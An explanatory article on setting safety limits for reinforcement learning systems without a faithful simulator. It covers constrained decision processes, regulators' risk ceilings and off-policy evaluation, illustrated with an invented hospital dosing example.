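# Setting safety limits for learning systems without a reliable simulator

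## What is a safety limit, and what is lost without a simulator?

A safety limit is a cap on the harm, risk or rule-breaking that a learning system may cause while it pursues its main goal. The idea comes up mostly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by acting, observing the results and adjusting its behaviour. For example, a warehouse robot might earn points for each parcel it delivers, and its safety limit would be the number of collisions its operators will tolerate. Researchers using simulated robots can try one limit, look at the result and try another. A hospital or a chemical plant usually can't, because no simulator reproduces its patients or reactors well enough, and testing a limit on the real ones risks the harm it is meant to prevent.

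### The constrained Markov decision process

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses an action in each situation. The reward is the number the system maximises, and the cost is a separate number that records harm or rule-breaking. A designer could combine the two by subtracting a penalty from the reward, but would then have to guess how many delivered parcels should offset one collision. Instead, the designer can set a limit, written d, on how much cost is acceptable.

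The standard mathematical setting is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward and a cost for each step, and the limit d. Over one episode (a delivery run, say, or one patient's treatment) the rewards add up to a total R and the costs to a total C. The task is to find the policy that solves

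maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d,

where E means the average over everything random in the policy and the world. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robots, describe this average-cost form as the most widely adopted in the field, and they call a policy safe when its average cost per episode stays below d = 25. Many training algorithms enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on cost that rises while the system exceeds the limit and falls while it complies.

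Often the formula also multiplies the cost at each step t by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor below 1, so later costs count for less. This changes what d means, because with γ = 0.99 a collision at step 100 counts as only about 0.37 of a collision. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, drop the discount from one of their safety formulas, arguing that in engineering a future threat often matters as much as a present one.

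In an invented example, a hospital wants a learned recommender to choose patients' doses of a blood thinner. The policy turns a patient's test results into a dose. The reward measures protection from blood clots. The cost is 1 if the patient's episode contains a dangerous event, here a major bleed, and 0 otherwise. The baseline policy is the doctors' current practice. The hospital has logged 10,000 patient episodes under it, of which 200 (2%) contain a dangerous event. Because the cost is always 0 or 1, the average cost equals the violation rate, the share of episodes with a dangerous event. A limit of d = 0.01 therefore allows a dangerous event in 1% of episodes.

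The hospital is fictional, but researchers have studied similar problems. In *Safety by Design*, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026) model dose selection with efficacy as the reward and toxicity as the cost. In *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021) used only hospital data to learn a policy for giving fluids and blood-pressure drugs to patients with sepsis.

### Other kinds of limit

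A safety limit can apply to quantities other than an average. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common formulations of safety constraints. Others exist, but four formulations matter most here.

A limit on the probability of a violation has the form

P(C > b) ≤ d,

where b is the cost that counts as a violation and d is now a probability. Chow and colleagues recommend it where failure is well defined, as when a robot either hits an obstacle or does not.

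A limit on every single step has the form

c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d at every step t, with probability 1,

where c(sₜ, aₜ) is the cost of the action taken at step t. A maximum reactor temperature is naturally a limit of this kind. Under an average-cost limit the reactor may still overheat now and then, as *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out with just this example. Engineers can also derive step limits from a total. If no step ever costs more than what remains of the episode's budget, the episode cannot exceed its budget, and Wachi and colleagues prove that the two requirements are equivalent.

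A limit on the worst few per cent of outcomes uses a quantity from finance, the conditional value-at-risk:

CVaR(C) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)] / (1 − α) } ≤ d.

With α = 0.95, this is the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes.

A limit relative to a baseline compares the new policy π with the present one, π₀:

P( E[C under π] < E[C under π₀] + ζ, given the logged data ) > 1 − δ.

Here ζ is a small allowance and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. Satija and colleagues apply the condition to every objective at once, so that a gain in one cannot offset a loss in another.

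The kind of safety limit matters as much as its value. Suppose system A has a harm score of 0 in 99 episodes and 2,500 in one, while system B has a harm score of 30 in every episode.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 25 | 30 |
| Episodes costing more than 25 | 1% | 100% |
| Average of the worst 5% of episodes | 500 | 30 |

An average-cost limit of 25 accepts A and rejects B. So does a rule that at most 5% of episodes may cost more than 25. That rule would still accept A if its one bad episode cost 2.5 million, because it doesn't take into account how far a cost exceeds 25. A limit of 100 on the cost of the worst 5% of episodes rejects A and accepts B. Which result is right depends on whether the 2,500 stands for something like scratches on a warehouse floor or a death.

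The average-cost limit does give some protection against disasters. Costs cannot be negative, so an average of 25 means that at most 25/2,500, or 1%, of episodes can cost 2,500 or more. System A is the worst case the limit permits. To hold such episodes to 1 in 10,000 using only a limit on the average, an engineer would have to lower d from 25 to 0.25. That would also rule out much harmless behaviour, which is one reason why Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limit the tail of the cost distribution instead. Wachi and colleagues note that stricter formulations, which require safety with probability 1, usually yield less reward.

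### What a faithful simulator supplies

A simulator is faithful if a policy's cost in simulation closely matches the cost it would incur in the real world. Developers can use such a simulator to estimate what a policy would cost without deploying it. Tomilin and colleagues train each policy for 500 million simulated steps, then average the final version's cost over 128 further episodes. Collisions during these runs cause no physical damage, however many occur.

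A simulator also lets an engineer estimate the lowest cost that any policy can achieve, called the floor, by training a policy to minimise cost and ignore reward. A limit above the floor is feasible, meaning that at least one available policy can meet it. The estimate is the lowest cost that some algorithm reached, so it may be above the true floor. This matters in practice, since none of the seven training methods in the CRAX comparison was best across all tasks.

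Finally, a simulator shows how much a tighter limit reduces reward. Let R*(d) be the highest average reward among policies whose average cost is at most d. Raising d only adds policies to choose from, so R*(d) never falls as d grows. Once d exceeds the average cost of the policy that would be best with no limit, R*(d) is flat and the limit no longer binds, meaning it doesn't affect which policy is best. Below that point, each reduction in d may lower R*(d), and the curve shows by how much.

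The curve can be steep, and its shape differs from task to task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports a test that applied the same limit, 20, to six simulated tasks. On a running task with a humanoid body, a standard method still earned a reward of 6,248. On two other tasks, pushing a box and pressing buttons, it earned 1.81 and 2.62, and every method's reward fell to near zero. Researchers in this field normally choose a separate limit for each task so that it is neither too loose nor too tight. They can do this because, in simulation, they can see the reward collapse and try another limit.

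A faithful simulator of the hospital's patients would give the bleeding rate under the new recommender, the lowest bleeding rate any dosing rule could reach, and the number of extra clots that would come with cutting the bleeding rate from 2% to 1% or 0.5%. Without one, the hospital knows only the doctors' 2% bleeding rate and the number of clots that occurred at that rate.

### No data, logged data, or a wrong simulator

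How much of this is lost depends on what the engineers have instead.

With no data at all, they have only assumptions. Dragazis and Pacchiano show what can be done with these. Before the first patient, their algorithm computes a starting dose from an assumed ceiling on average toxicity at full dose, an assumed scale m for random variation, the limit, and the accepted chance δ of exceeding it:

effect of first dose ≤ limit / (ceiling + m × √(2 ln(1/δ))).

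With a limit of 1, a ceiling of 3, variation of 0.5 and δ = 1%, the first dose may have about 22% of the full effect. If the true ceiling is 6, the correct figure is about 13%, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake. A dose of zero is always safe in this model, but it does not treat the patient. In some settings even the limit is unknown beforehand. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle entering an unfamiliar area, and proposes an algorithm that estimates the limit as it goes. The algorithm guarantees that total violations grow roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. The violation rate therefore shrinks over time, but without a simulator the early violations occur in the real system.

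The hospital works from logged data, which give a good estimate of how well the baseline policy performs. They are much weaker evidence about a new policy, because no record contains the outcome of a dose the doctors did not give. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary supervised learning, where one can check predictions against held-out answers. Off-policy evaluation estimates a new policy's performance from another policy's data, but the estimates are often biased or vary widely. Their accuracy depends heavily on coverage, the extent to which the records contain the actions the new policy would take.

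Plotting each logged episode's reward against its cost and tracing the best reward at each level of cost does not reliably give the curve R*(d). *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines such a frontier and explains that some logged episodes combine high reward with low cost only because they began in lucky conditions. The frontier describes episodes, whereas the engineer has to choose a policy. In the hospital's records, 9,800 episodes have a cost of zero, but this does not mean that some dosing rule would bring the violation rate to zero.

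Engineers also can't count on getting a lower cost by setting a lower target. The method introduced in that paper takes a target cost as an input, but *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) reports eight simulated tasks on which the method exceeded the cost budget at every target tried, the lowest being a fifth of that budget.

A relative limit avoids part of the difficulty. Satija and colleagues object that the constrained Markov decision process assumes the limit is known in advance, and they instead require a policy to be no worse than the baseline. At least one policy, the baseline itself, is sure to meet this requirement. But the hospital then adopts the doctors' 2% as its standard, whether or not 2% is acceptable.

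A simulator that misrepresents reality is the most deceptive case, since it supplies every number that a faithful one would. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, trained policies for a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot across many simulated versions of each machine, with the physical properties varied at random. This is common practice in robotics. The policies met the cost limit in simulation and violated it dramatically on the real machines. A bound in the same paper shows how this can happen:

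real cost ≤ simulated cost + (γ / (1 − γ)) × L × D.

D is the average gap per step between the simulated and the real next state, and L measures how sharply future cost changes with a small change in state. With γ = 0.99 the first factor is 99, so a small error at each step can add up to a large error in total cost.

If engineers knew L and D, they could subtract the last term from d and train against the smaller number. But they can only measure L and D on the real system, which they don't have. As and colleagues instead add a penalty to the cost wherever the simulated versions disagree about what happens next. With the penalty, both machines stayed within the limit. The results come from five trials of the car and ten of the robot, which are encouraging about average cost but too few to show much about rare failures. The penalty also misses errors that all the simulated versions share.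 In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, Han and Feng (2026) instead have the system start cautiously in the real environment and become less cautious as it works out which environment it is in. This requires some real operation before anyone can rely on the result.

### Three ways a limit can be wrong

A limit may be impossible for any policy to meet. Some of the hospital's patients would bleed at any dose, or with no drug at all. If that happens in 0.5% of episodes, a limit of 0.1% is infeasible no matter how much the system is trained.

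Sometimes only a useless policy may be able to meet a limit. If the hospital counted only the bleeds that the drug causes, a recommender that never prescribed it would satisfy any limit, even zero, but would prevent no clots. The box-pushing and button-pressing tasks came close to this. A limit that is too tight can even delay safe behaviour during training. In a simulated air-hockey task, *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that strict fixed limits left the system with too little experience to learn where the dangers were.

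A limit may also permit serious harm. At d = 5%, the hospital would accept 500 dangerous events in 10,000 episodes, 300 more than occur under its doctors' care today, so a recommender could meet the limit while making patients worse off. Even a limit that looks strict can be too loose if the cost leaves out something important. The hospital's cost is 1 for any major bleed, whether the patient recovers in a week or dies. A policy that cut the rate of major bleeds from 2% to 1% would meet a limit of 1% even if every remaining bleed were fatal.

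## Where does the number come from?

A hospital that needs a limit for its dosing recommender could borrow one from a safety regulator, start from its doctors' own record, ask experts, or weigh bleeds against clots. Each method gives a figure but requires the hospital to assume something it can't check beforehand.

### Ceilings on the risk of death

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, by Britain's regulator of workplace risk, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets a ceiling on the yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. HSE considers a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable because it is very small next to the yearly risk of death people already face, which is about 1 in 100 averaged over a lifetime. Between these limits, an employer must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until further precautions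 would be out of proportion to the harm they prevent.

To turn such a ceiling into an operating limit, the engineer first converts it to an hourly rate. For an employee who works near the warehouse robot for 2,000 hours a year, a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 per year is 5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. That ceiling covers every cause of death at work, so the engineer has to decide what share the robot may use. With a tenth of the ceiling, the robot's limit is 5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. If the limit is on collisions instead of deaths, the engineer also needs to know what fraction of collisions are fatal. At one death per 10,000 collisions, the limit is one collision per 2,000 hours. Only the 1 in 1,000 comes from HSE, while the tenth and the 1 in 10,000 are the engineer's guesses.

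A ceiling is also a poor value for d. HSE says its upper limits "rarely bite", partly because most British industries do much better. Employers must also keep reducing a risk even when it is under the ceiling. Standard constrained learning algorithms have no equivalent of that duty. If more cost brings more reward, training pushes the cost up to the limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* tested a standard algorithm on three robot navigation tasks with limits of 20, 35 and 40, and the algorithm's average costs settled at 20.7, 36.2 and 38.3. A learning system with HSE's ceiling as its limit could therefore make a fairly safe workplace much more dangerous without breaking the limit.

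### From an accident rate to a single failure

Aviation regulators divide their figure by cause. *AMJ 25.1309*, guidance on the safety of aircraft systems, starts from a rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributes about 10% of these accidents to the aircraft's systems. It concludes that the systems of a new design should cause no more than one serious accident per 10 million hours. Engineers can't check this total until they have analysed every system together, so the guidance assumes ("arbitrarily", in its own word) that about 100 different failures could each prevent a safe flight and landing. The limit for each failure is then

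10⁻⁶ × 10% ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The division is sound for 100 failures, because the chance that at least one occurs is never more than the sum of their separate chances, whether or not they are independent. But an aircraft with 500 such failures, each exactly at its limit, could have five times the intended accident rate. It is also unclear how to apply the method to a learned policy, since a neural network has no list of separate failures to count.

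Accounts differ on what the figure of one per 10 million hours represents. *Regulatory Article 1230*, from Britain's military aviation regulator, describes it as roughly the historical rate of crashes with technical causes, so a new aircraft only has to be no worse than earlier ones. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, systems used to cause four accidents per 10 million hours, and the target of fewer than one was meant as an improvement.

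In a footnote to its 2022 regulation on automated vehicles, the European Commission suggested a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, derived from EU accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leads to no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. A vehicle that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so dividing the limit equally would allow about 3 × 10⁻¹² deaths per decision. An equal division isn't very useful, because most decisions on an empty road carry almost no risk and a few carry a lot.

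Guidance on the regulation from JRC, the Commission's research centre, instead describes weighting each traffic situation by how often it occurs. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the vehicle once in 100 hours, and engineers allot this situation a tenth of the total limit, or 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. The vehicle may then fail fatally in at most one such encounter in a million. JRC also describes splitting such a figure further, citing ISO 21448, the international standard for hazards caused by inadequate sensing or driving rules rather than broken parts. If a death requires both the camera and the radar to miss the pedestrian, and they miss independently, each may miss one pedestrian in 1,000, a rate engineers can test.

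These limits are sufficient only if the sensors fail independently. If fog affects both sensors, so that the radar misses one in ten of the pedestrians the camera misses, then one pedestrian in 10,000 goes undetected by both. Each sensor still meets its own limit, but the vehicle fails 100 times as often as intended.

The original accident data can be misleading too. JRC notes that the 10⁻⁷ figure doesn't account for how well competent, careful drivers perform, although the regulation requires manufacturers to consider this where data exist. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objects to using decades-old national data on mixed vehicle types to set a criterion for automated valet parking. Vehicles in a car park move slowly and rarely kill anyone, so a rate that includes motorways could permit a large deterioration in safety. France's transport directorate, DGITM (2022), calculates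 separate reference rates for different kinds of vehicle and service. This reduces the problem, but each rate is then based on fewer accidents.

### The competent and careful driver

Regulators can also compare a system with an idealised person. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), which governs automated lane keeping, requires the system to do at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", and an annex now represents this driver with two mathematical models. The regulation also sets limits that apply at every moment, such as the rule that a car travelling at 60 km/h must stay at least 1.6 seconds behind the vehicle in front.

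In one model, once a car in the next lane strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of that lane, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 100 km/h, a car travels 32 metres in those 1.15 seconds. The models help determine which crashes count as preventable, so the reaction times act as a safety limit. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, note that the regulation gives no source or rationale for the reaction times.

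Both models were run on 38 real near-crashes in which another car had cut in. The human drivers had avoided a collision every time, but the model with fixed reaction times crashed in three cases. The other model generally braked much earlier than the humans, possibly because it overreacts to small sideways movements. The comparison somewhat favors the humans, since an event only counts as a near-crash if the driver avoided a collision. Even so, a model of a careful driver should probably avoid collisions that ordinary volunteers avoided.

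The UN's newer rules for automated driving do not set a number. According to UN News (2026), they require a system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver and manufacturers to run audited safety management systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the human driver as a general concept. Manufacturers explain how they apply it, and no single approach is presumed to be better. This avoids fixing a doubtful reaction time in law, but it lets a manufacturer propose the standard for judging its own product.

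### No worse than today

The hospital doesn't need an imaginary doctor, because it has the records of real ones. The procedure is to measure the violation rate under the baseline policy and set d equal to it, or lower by a chosen margin. If the hospital's 10,000 logged episodes are independent, an approximate 95% interval for the doctors' underlying rate is

2% ± 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 10,000) = 2% ± 0.27%,

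or about 1.7% to 2.3%. The table compares two limits, "no worse" (2%) and "a quarter better" (1.5%), with what the doctors would have achieved. It assumes that the recommender ends up exactly at its limit.

| True rate under the doctors | Change in bleeds per 10,000 at d = 2% | Change at d = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 30 more | 20 fewer |
| 2.0% | none | 50 fewer |
| 2.3% | 30 fewer | 80 fewer |

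A limit of "no worse" may therefore allow the recommender to be somewhat worse than the doctors. The hospital could guard against this by setting d at 1.7%, but if the doctors' true rate is 2.3%, the recommender would have to cut it by about a quarter, which may not be feasible. A smaller hospital with 20 bleeds in 1,000 episodes would have an interval of roughly 1.1% to 2.9%, which is too wide to support a strong claim that the recommender is better or worse.

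The interval accounts only for chance variation. Suppose a quarter of major bleeds happen after patients go home, and the hospital never hears of them. The true rate is then about 2.7%. If the new system includes follow-up that catches every bleed, a recommender that doses exactly as the doctors did will appear to break a 2% limit. The reverse can happen if the new system records fewer bleeds. JRC warns of a similar difficulty with crash data, where databases record severity differently.

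JRC suggests that manufacturers may take into account the public's low tolerance of crashes by automated vehicles when choosing the margin, and that making the criteria more demanding over time may be good practice. It gives no figure for either adjustment.

### Expert judgement

Where there is no suitable record, someone has to make a judgement. HSE regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. The criterion goes back to Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived around a group of industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers decided that it was just tolerable after improvements. HSE then applied this judgement to major industrial sites in general, but warned that the criterion may not suit very different hazards, such as burst dams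 or crushes in sports stadiums.

A limit per site also does not account for the number of sites. A country with 100 sites, each at the limit, could expect such an accident about once every 50 years. The total risk grows in the same way when a company copies a learning system to many warehouses or hospitals.

HSE described a more systematic procedure for workplace chemicals. Experts looked for the highest exposure at which studies had found no harm, then lowered it to allow for uncertainty. HSE adopted the resulting standard only if good practice could meet it. For dangerous substances with no known safe level, it set a maximum that was reasonably practicable in the work where exposure was hardest to control. This limit was feasible but looser than most workplaces needed, so employers also had to reduce exposure below it as far as was reasonably practicable.

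### Limits inferred from demonstrations

Experts can't always put their limits into numbers, but they may still act within them. Several methods try to infer a limit from what experts do, assuming that a skilled person who passes up a gain probably has a reason. If doctors stop at 5 mg of a drug although 6 mg would prevent more clots, perhaps 6 mg is unsafe.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, apply this reasoning through a condition from optimisation theory. Measure cost so that the limit is zero, and ignore for simplicity how one step affects the next. An expert's action a in state s should then satisfy

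∇r(s, a) = λ∇c(s, a), with λ ≥ 0, c(s, a) ≤ 0 and λ × c(s, a) = 0.

Here ∇ means the rate of change as the action varies, and λ is the Lagrange multiplier. If a larger dose would still increase the reward, the left side is not zero, so λ must be positive. Then c must be zero, which means the expert's dose is exactly at the limit, 5 mg in the example.

The method first learns from the demonstrations how the system responds to actions. It then uses this model to generate behaviour that is close to the expert's but would have earned more reward, and treats that behaviour as probably unsafe. Nobody has to carry out an unsafe action to provide the data. In simulated robot tasks, the method learned constraints better than earlier methods that also worked from fixed data. It assumes that the experts are close to optimal and, in its main version, that the reward is known. It could not distinguish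 a doctor who stops at 5 mg because the tablets come in that size from one who stops because of worry about bleeding.

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) infers rules about order and timing, such as keeping a peg in contact with a hole while inserting it. One algorithm searches for a rule that every demonstration obeys and that the policies learned so far often break. It alternates with a second algorithm, which learns the most rewarding policy that obeys the new rule. Many rules can fit the same demonstrations, so the search favours simple ones. The method assumes that the experts never break the true rule. It could not find an acceptable bleeding rate, because the doctors' records contain 200 bleeds and don't show whether the doctors considered that number acceptable.

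### Limits inferred from people's judgements

People can often judge behaviour that they couldn't demonstrate. Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, start from a single label, safe or unsafe, for each episode. The simplest approach is to learn a cost for every step, together with a limit b, so that

P(episode is safe) = σ(b − total cost),

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Adding 10 to the limit and 10 to every episode's total cost leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the labels can't determine the limit. Low and Kumar's main method does without b. It learns a score between 0 and 1 for each step, and the product of the scores estimates the probability that the episode is safe. But the designer still has to decide what share of episodes should be safe. Low and Kumar chose 0.9, which allows a violation rate of 10%, five times the hospital's present rate.

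The preference paper combines safety labels with comparisons. People see two episodes and choose the one they prefer, and the method learns a cost Ĉ for each so that

P(people prefer episode 1 to episode 2) = σ(Ĉ₂ − Ĉ₁).

The method uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores. It treats a "safe" label as a comparison with an imaginary episode exactly at the limit. That episode is given a learned cost of zero, so zero serves as the limit during training.

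Ranking episodes correctly isn't enough, because the limit applies to their average cost. Suppose the true limit is 40, nine episodes have a true cost of 10, and a tenth has a true cost of 400. The average is 49, which is over the limit. Learned costs of −1 for the nine and +2 for the tenth would rank and label all ten correctly, but their average is −0.7, which is below zero, so the policy would appear safe.

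The paper's remedy is a "dead zone". Training pushes the learned cost of unsafe episodes above a margin δ, rather than just above zero, which stretches the high end of the scale. If the tenth episode had a learned cost of 10, the average would be 0.1 and the policy would correctly fail. On a simulated button-pressing task with a cost limit of 40, a policy trained with the standard model had a true average cost of 50.8. The full new method reduced this to 37.5, close to the 38.3 of an algorithm that used the true costs.

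These results depend on having a simulator. The full method keeps collecting labels on the new policy's behaviour during training and adjusts δ to match them. With the cost model trained on old data only, the average cost exceeded the limit on two tasks, at 22.7 against 20 and 37.5 against 35. Without a simulator, the fresh labels would have to come from real operation. The method also assumes that people judge without errors or contradictions and already have a limit in mind, since nobody can label an episode as safe without some idea of how much cost is too much.

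In the hospital, people would presumably label every episode with a major bleed unsafe and every other episode safe. Even perfect labels would therefore not settle whether the limit on major bleeds should be 1% or 2% of patients. To find out, the hospital would have to ask people to compare whole policies, showing them the number of bleeds and clots under each.

### Weighing harm against benefit

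Suppose the hospital somehow knew the best policy at each limit, with these invented results:

| Limit | Bleeds per 10,000 | Clots per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 300 |
| 1% | 100 | 360 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 500 |

Tightening the limit from 2% to 1% prevents 100 bleeds and causes 60 clots, or 0.6 clots per bleed prevented. Tightening it further to 0.5% prevents another 50 bleeds and causes another 140 clots, or 2.8 per bleed prevented. If the hospital considers a bleed and a clot equally bad, it should choose 1%. If it considers a bleed as bad as three clots, it should choose 0.5%.

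The calculation also works in reverse. A hospital that knows the table and chooses 1% is treating one bleed as equivalent to between 0.6 and 2.8 clots. Setting a limit implies a relative weight on harm, even if nobody states one, and in training the Lagrange multiplier serves as this weight. A designer who uses a limit to avoid guessing how many parcels offset a collision has still made that guess implicitly, but needs the trade-off curve to find out what it was.

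Before deployment, the hospital has only the doctors' record, which gives at best one row of the table. Estimates of the other rows would need to be quite accurate. If the estimate for the 0.5% limit were 520 clots instead of 500, tightening the limit from 1% to 0.5% would appear to cause 3.2 more clots per bleed prevented. A hospital that considers one bleed as bad as three clots would then choose 1%, so a 4% error in one estimate would double the limit it chooses.

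Regulators sometimes weigh harm against benefit without a full trade-off curve. HSE advises against significant new housing near a chemical plant if the yearly risk of death there would exceed 10 in a million, a tenth of its general ceiling for the public. It reasons that refusing permission for new homes costs relatively little, whereas making existing developments safer can be very expensive. This supports a stricter limit for new housing, but not the specific factor of ten.

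### How much harm, and to whom

Even with enough data to fill in its table of bleeds and clots, the hospital would have to decide whether a bleed is as bad as one clot or three. HSE acknowledges that there are no generally agreed weights for comparing, say, a child's death with an elderly person's, or a death from cancer with one from a less dreaded cause.

It also matters who is exposed. The hospital's patients bear the risk of bleeding and get the protection from clots. In the warehouse, the workers bear the risk of collisions, while the company and its customers get most of the benefit. HSE's ceiling for workers is ten times as high as its ceiling for the public, who did not choose the risk but bear it for the benefit of society as a whole. HSE adds that a hazard with a low average risk can still fall unfairly on the young, the elderly or other vulnerable people.

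The overall rate can stay the same while one group's rate rises. Suppose that 8,000 of the hospital's episodes involve patients under 75, with 80 bleeds, and 2,000 involve older patients, with 120. A new recommender that caused 40 bleeds in the younger group and 160 in the older group would leave the overall rate at 2%. It would meet a "no worse" limit while raising the older patients' rate from 6% to 8%. The hospital could set a separate limit for each group, but it would have to choose the groups and would have less data on each. By the same calculation as before, the doctors' present rate for older patients could be anywhere from about 5% to 7%.

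## Can records of past operation predict whether a limit will be met?

The hospital has records of 10,000 patients whom its doctors treated and wants to know how many would have bled if the recommender had chosen the doses. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from the records alone.

Most research in the field estimates reward, but the same formulas can estimate harm. They tend to be accurate when the new policy is close to the old one and the harm is common. They are near their least reliable when the limit is strict and the new policy is very different.

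### Reweighting the records

Suppose the doctors gave a high dose to a quarter of their patients and the recommender would give it to half. If an engineer counts each high-dose record twice and each low-dose record as two-thirds of a record, the reweighted records have the mix of doses that the recommender would have produced. This method is importance sampling. When an episode has several decisions, its weight is the product of the ratios at all T steps:

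w = π(a₁|s₁)/π₀(a₁|s₁) × … × π(a_T|s_T)/π₀(a_T|s_T).

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy chooses action a in state s, and π₀(a|s) is the same probability for the baseline policy. The estimate is the weighted average over n episodes:

estimated cost = (w₁C₁ + … + wₙCₙ) / n.

The formula contains no terms for how patients respond to a dose, so the engineer needs no simulator. Thomas (2015) shows in *Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the probabilities of these responses cancel, because a patient's response to a given dose has the same probability whoever chose the dose. Thomas also proves that the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors would average out to zero if the hospital could collect its records many times over.

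With only one set of records, the error can be enormous. Suppose the doctors chose between two doses at each of ten steps as if by coin toss, while the recommender picks one dose with certainty at each step. A record matches the recommender only if the doctors chose its dose all ten times, which has a probability of 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Matching records get a weight of 1,024 and all the others get zero. Only about ten of the hospital's 10,000 records would match. If the recommender's true bleeding rate is 2%, those ten would contain 0.2 bleeds on average.

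| Bleeds among the matching records | Chance | Estimated bleeding rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 0% |
| One | 16% | about 10% |
| Two or more | 2% | about 20% or more |

This recommender causes bleeds in 2% of patients, twice the hospital's limit of 1%, yet the estimate would be zero four times in five. No possible estimate is close to 1% or 2%. The standard error is 4.5 percentage points, compared with 0.14 if the hospital treated 10,000 patients with the recommender itself.

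Several variants reduce the error. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

estimated cost = (w₁C₁ + … + wₙCₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

This keeps the estimate within the range of the recorded costs, so a huge weight can't produce a bleeding rate of 300%. It also introduces some bias. With a single usable record, for example, the estimate is that patient's cost. The bias shrinks as usable records accumulate, but in the ten-step example the weighted estimate is the proportion who bled among about ten patients, which is no better than before.

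Per-decision importance sampling weights each cost using only the decisions made up to that point, since a dose on day six can't cause a bleed on day two. If the 200 logged bleeds are spread evenly over the ten steps, about 20 of them followed an unbroken run of matching doses, and the standard error falls to about 2 percentage points. But roughly ten of those 20 bleeds happened at the first step and hardly any at the last, so the estimate contains almost no information about harm late in treatment. If the records show only whether the patient survived to the end, per-decision and ordinary importance sampling give the same estimate.

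Wang, Gao and Zha (2020), in *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a way of avoiding the long product. They weight each step by how often the new policy would visit that state compared with the old one, then by the ratio for the single action taken there:

estimated cost per step = average of [ d(s)/d₀(s) × π(a|s)/π₀(a|s) × c(s, a) ],

where d(s) and d₀(s) are the shares of time that the two policies spend in state s. Two ratios replace ten. But nobody has observed the new policy, so the engineer has to infer d(s) from the logged moves between states, and any error there carries over into the cost.

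### Fitting a model to the records

Another approach is to learn how much cost tends to follow each action. Let Q(s, a) be the average cost still to come if a patient in state s gets dose a now and the new policy chooses every later dose. For the tenth step, the engineer fits Q to the recorded costs. For each earlier step, working backwards, the engineer fits

Q(s, a) ≈ average of [ c + Q(s′, π(s′)) ],

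where c is the cost at that step, s′ is the patient's next state and π(s′) is the dose the new policy would choose there. Averaging the first step's Q over the patients' starting states, with the new policy's first dose, gives the estimate. Researchers call this fitted Q evaluation.

It uses the records far more efficiently, because a record is useful at any step where the dose matches. In the ten-step example, half the records are usable at every step, or 5,000 instead of ten. But the state has to include everything in a patient's history that affects what happens next. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, ask whether it is enough to know the last dose of a drug, the total so far, or every dose separately. If bleeding depends on the total and the state contains only today's test result, the fitted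 costs will be wrong however many records there are.

Their experiment suggests how much the choice can matter. They sorted patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, into 100 groups by their current measurements and learned a treatment policy from the groups. When they repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatments, although the data and the algorithm were the same.

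An engineer can also build a simulator from the records by estimating how likely patients are to move from one state to another. Gottesman and colleagues found that estimates from such a simulator were steady but far too optimistic. On a scale where the doctors' own results scored about 30 and saving every patient would have scored about 50, the simulator produced estimates as high as 70. A policy could reach that score only by preventing every death and more than halving the average stay.

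Doubly robust estimators combine a fitted model with importance weights. For a single decision, the estimate is

estimated cost = average of [ Q(s, π(s)) + w × (C − Q(s, a)) ].

The first term is the model's prediction for the new policy, and the second corrects that prediction using the model's errors on records that match the new policy. When there are several decisions in sequence, the engineer applies the same correction at each step, working from the last to the first. *GrowthHacker* (2025) explains that the result is unbiased if either the model or the baseline policy's action probabilities are correct.

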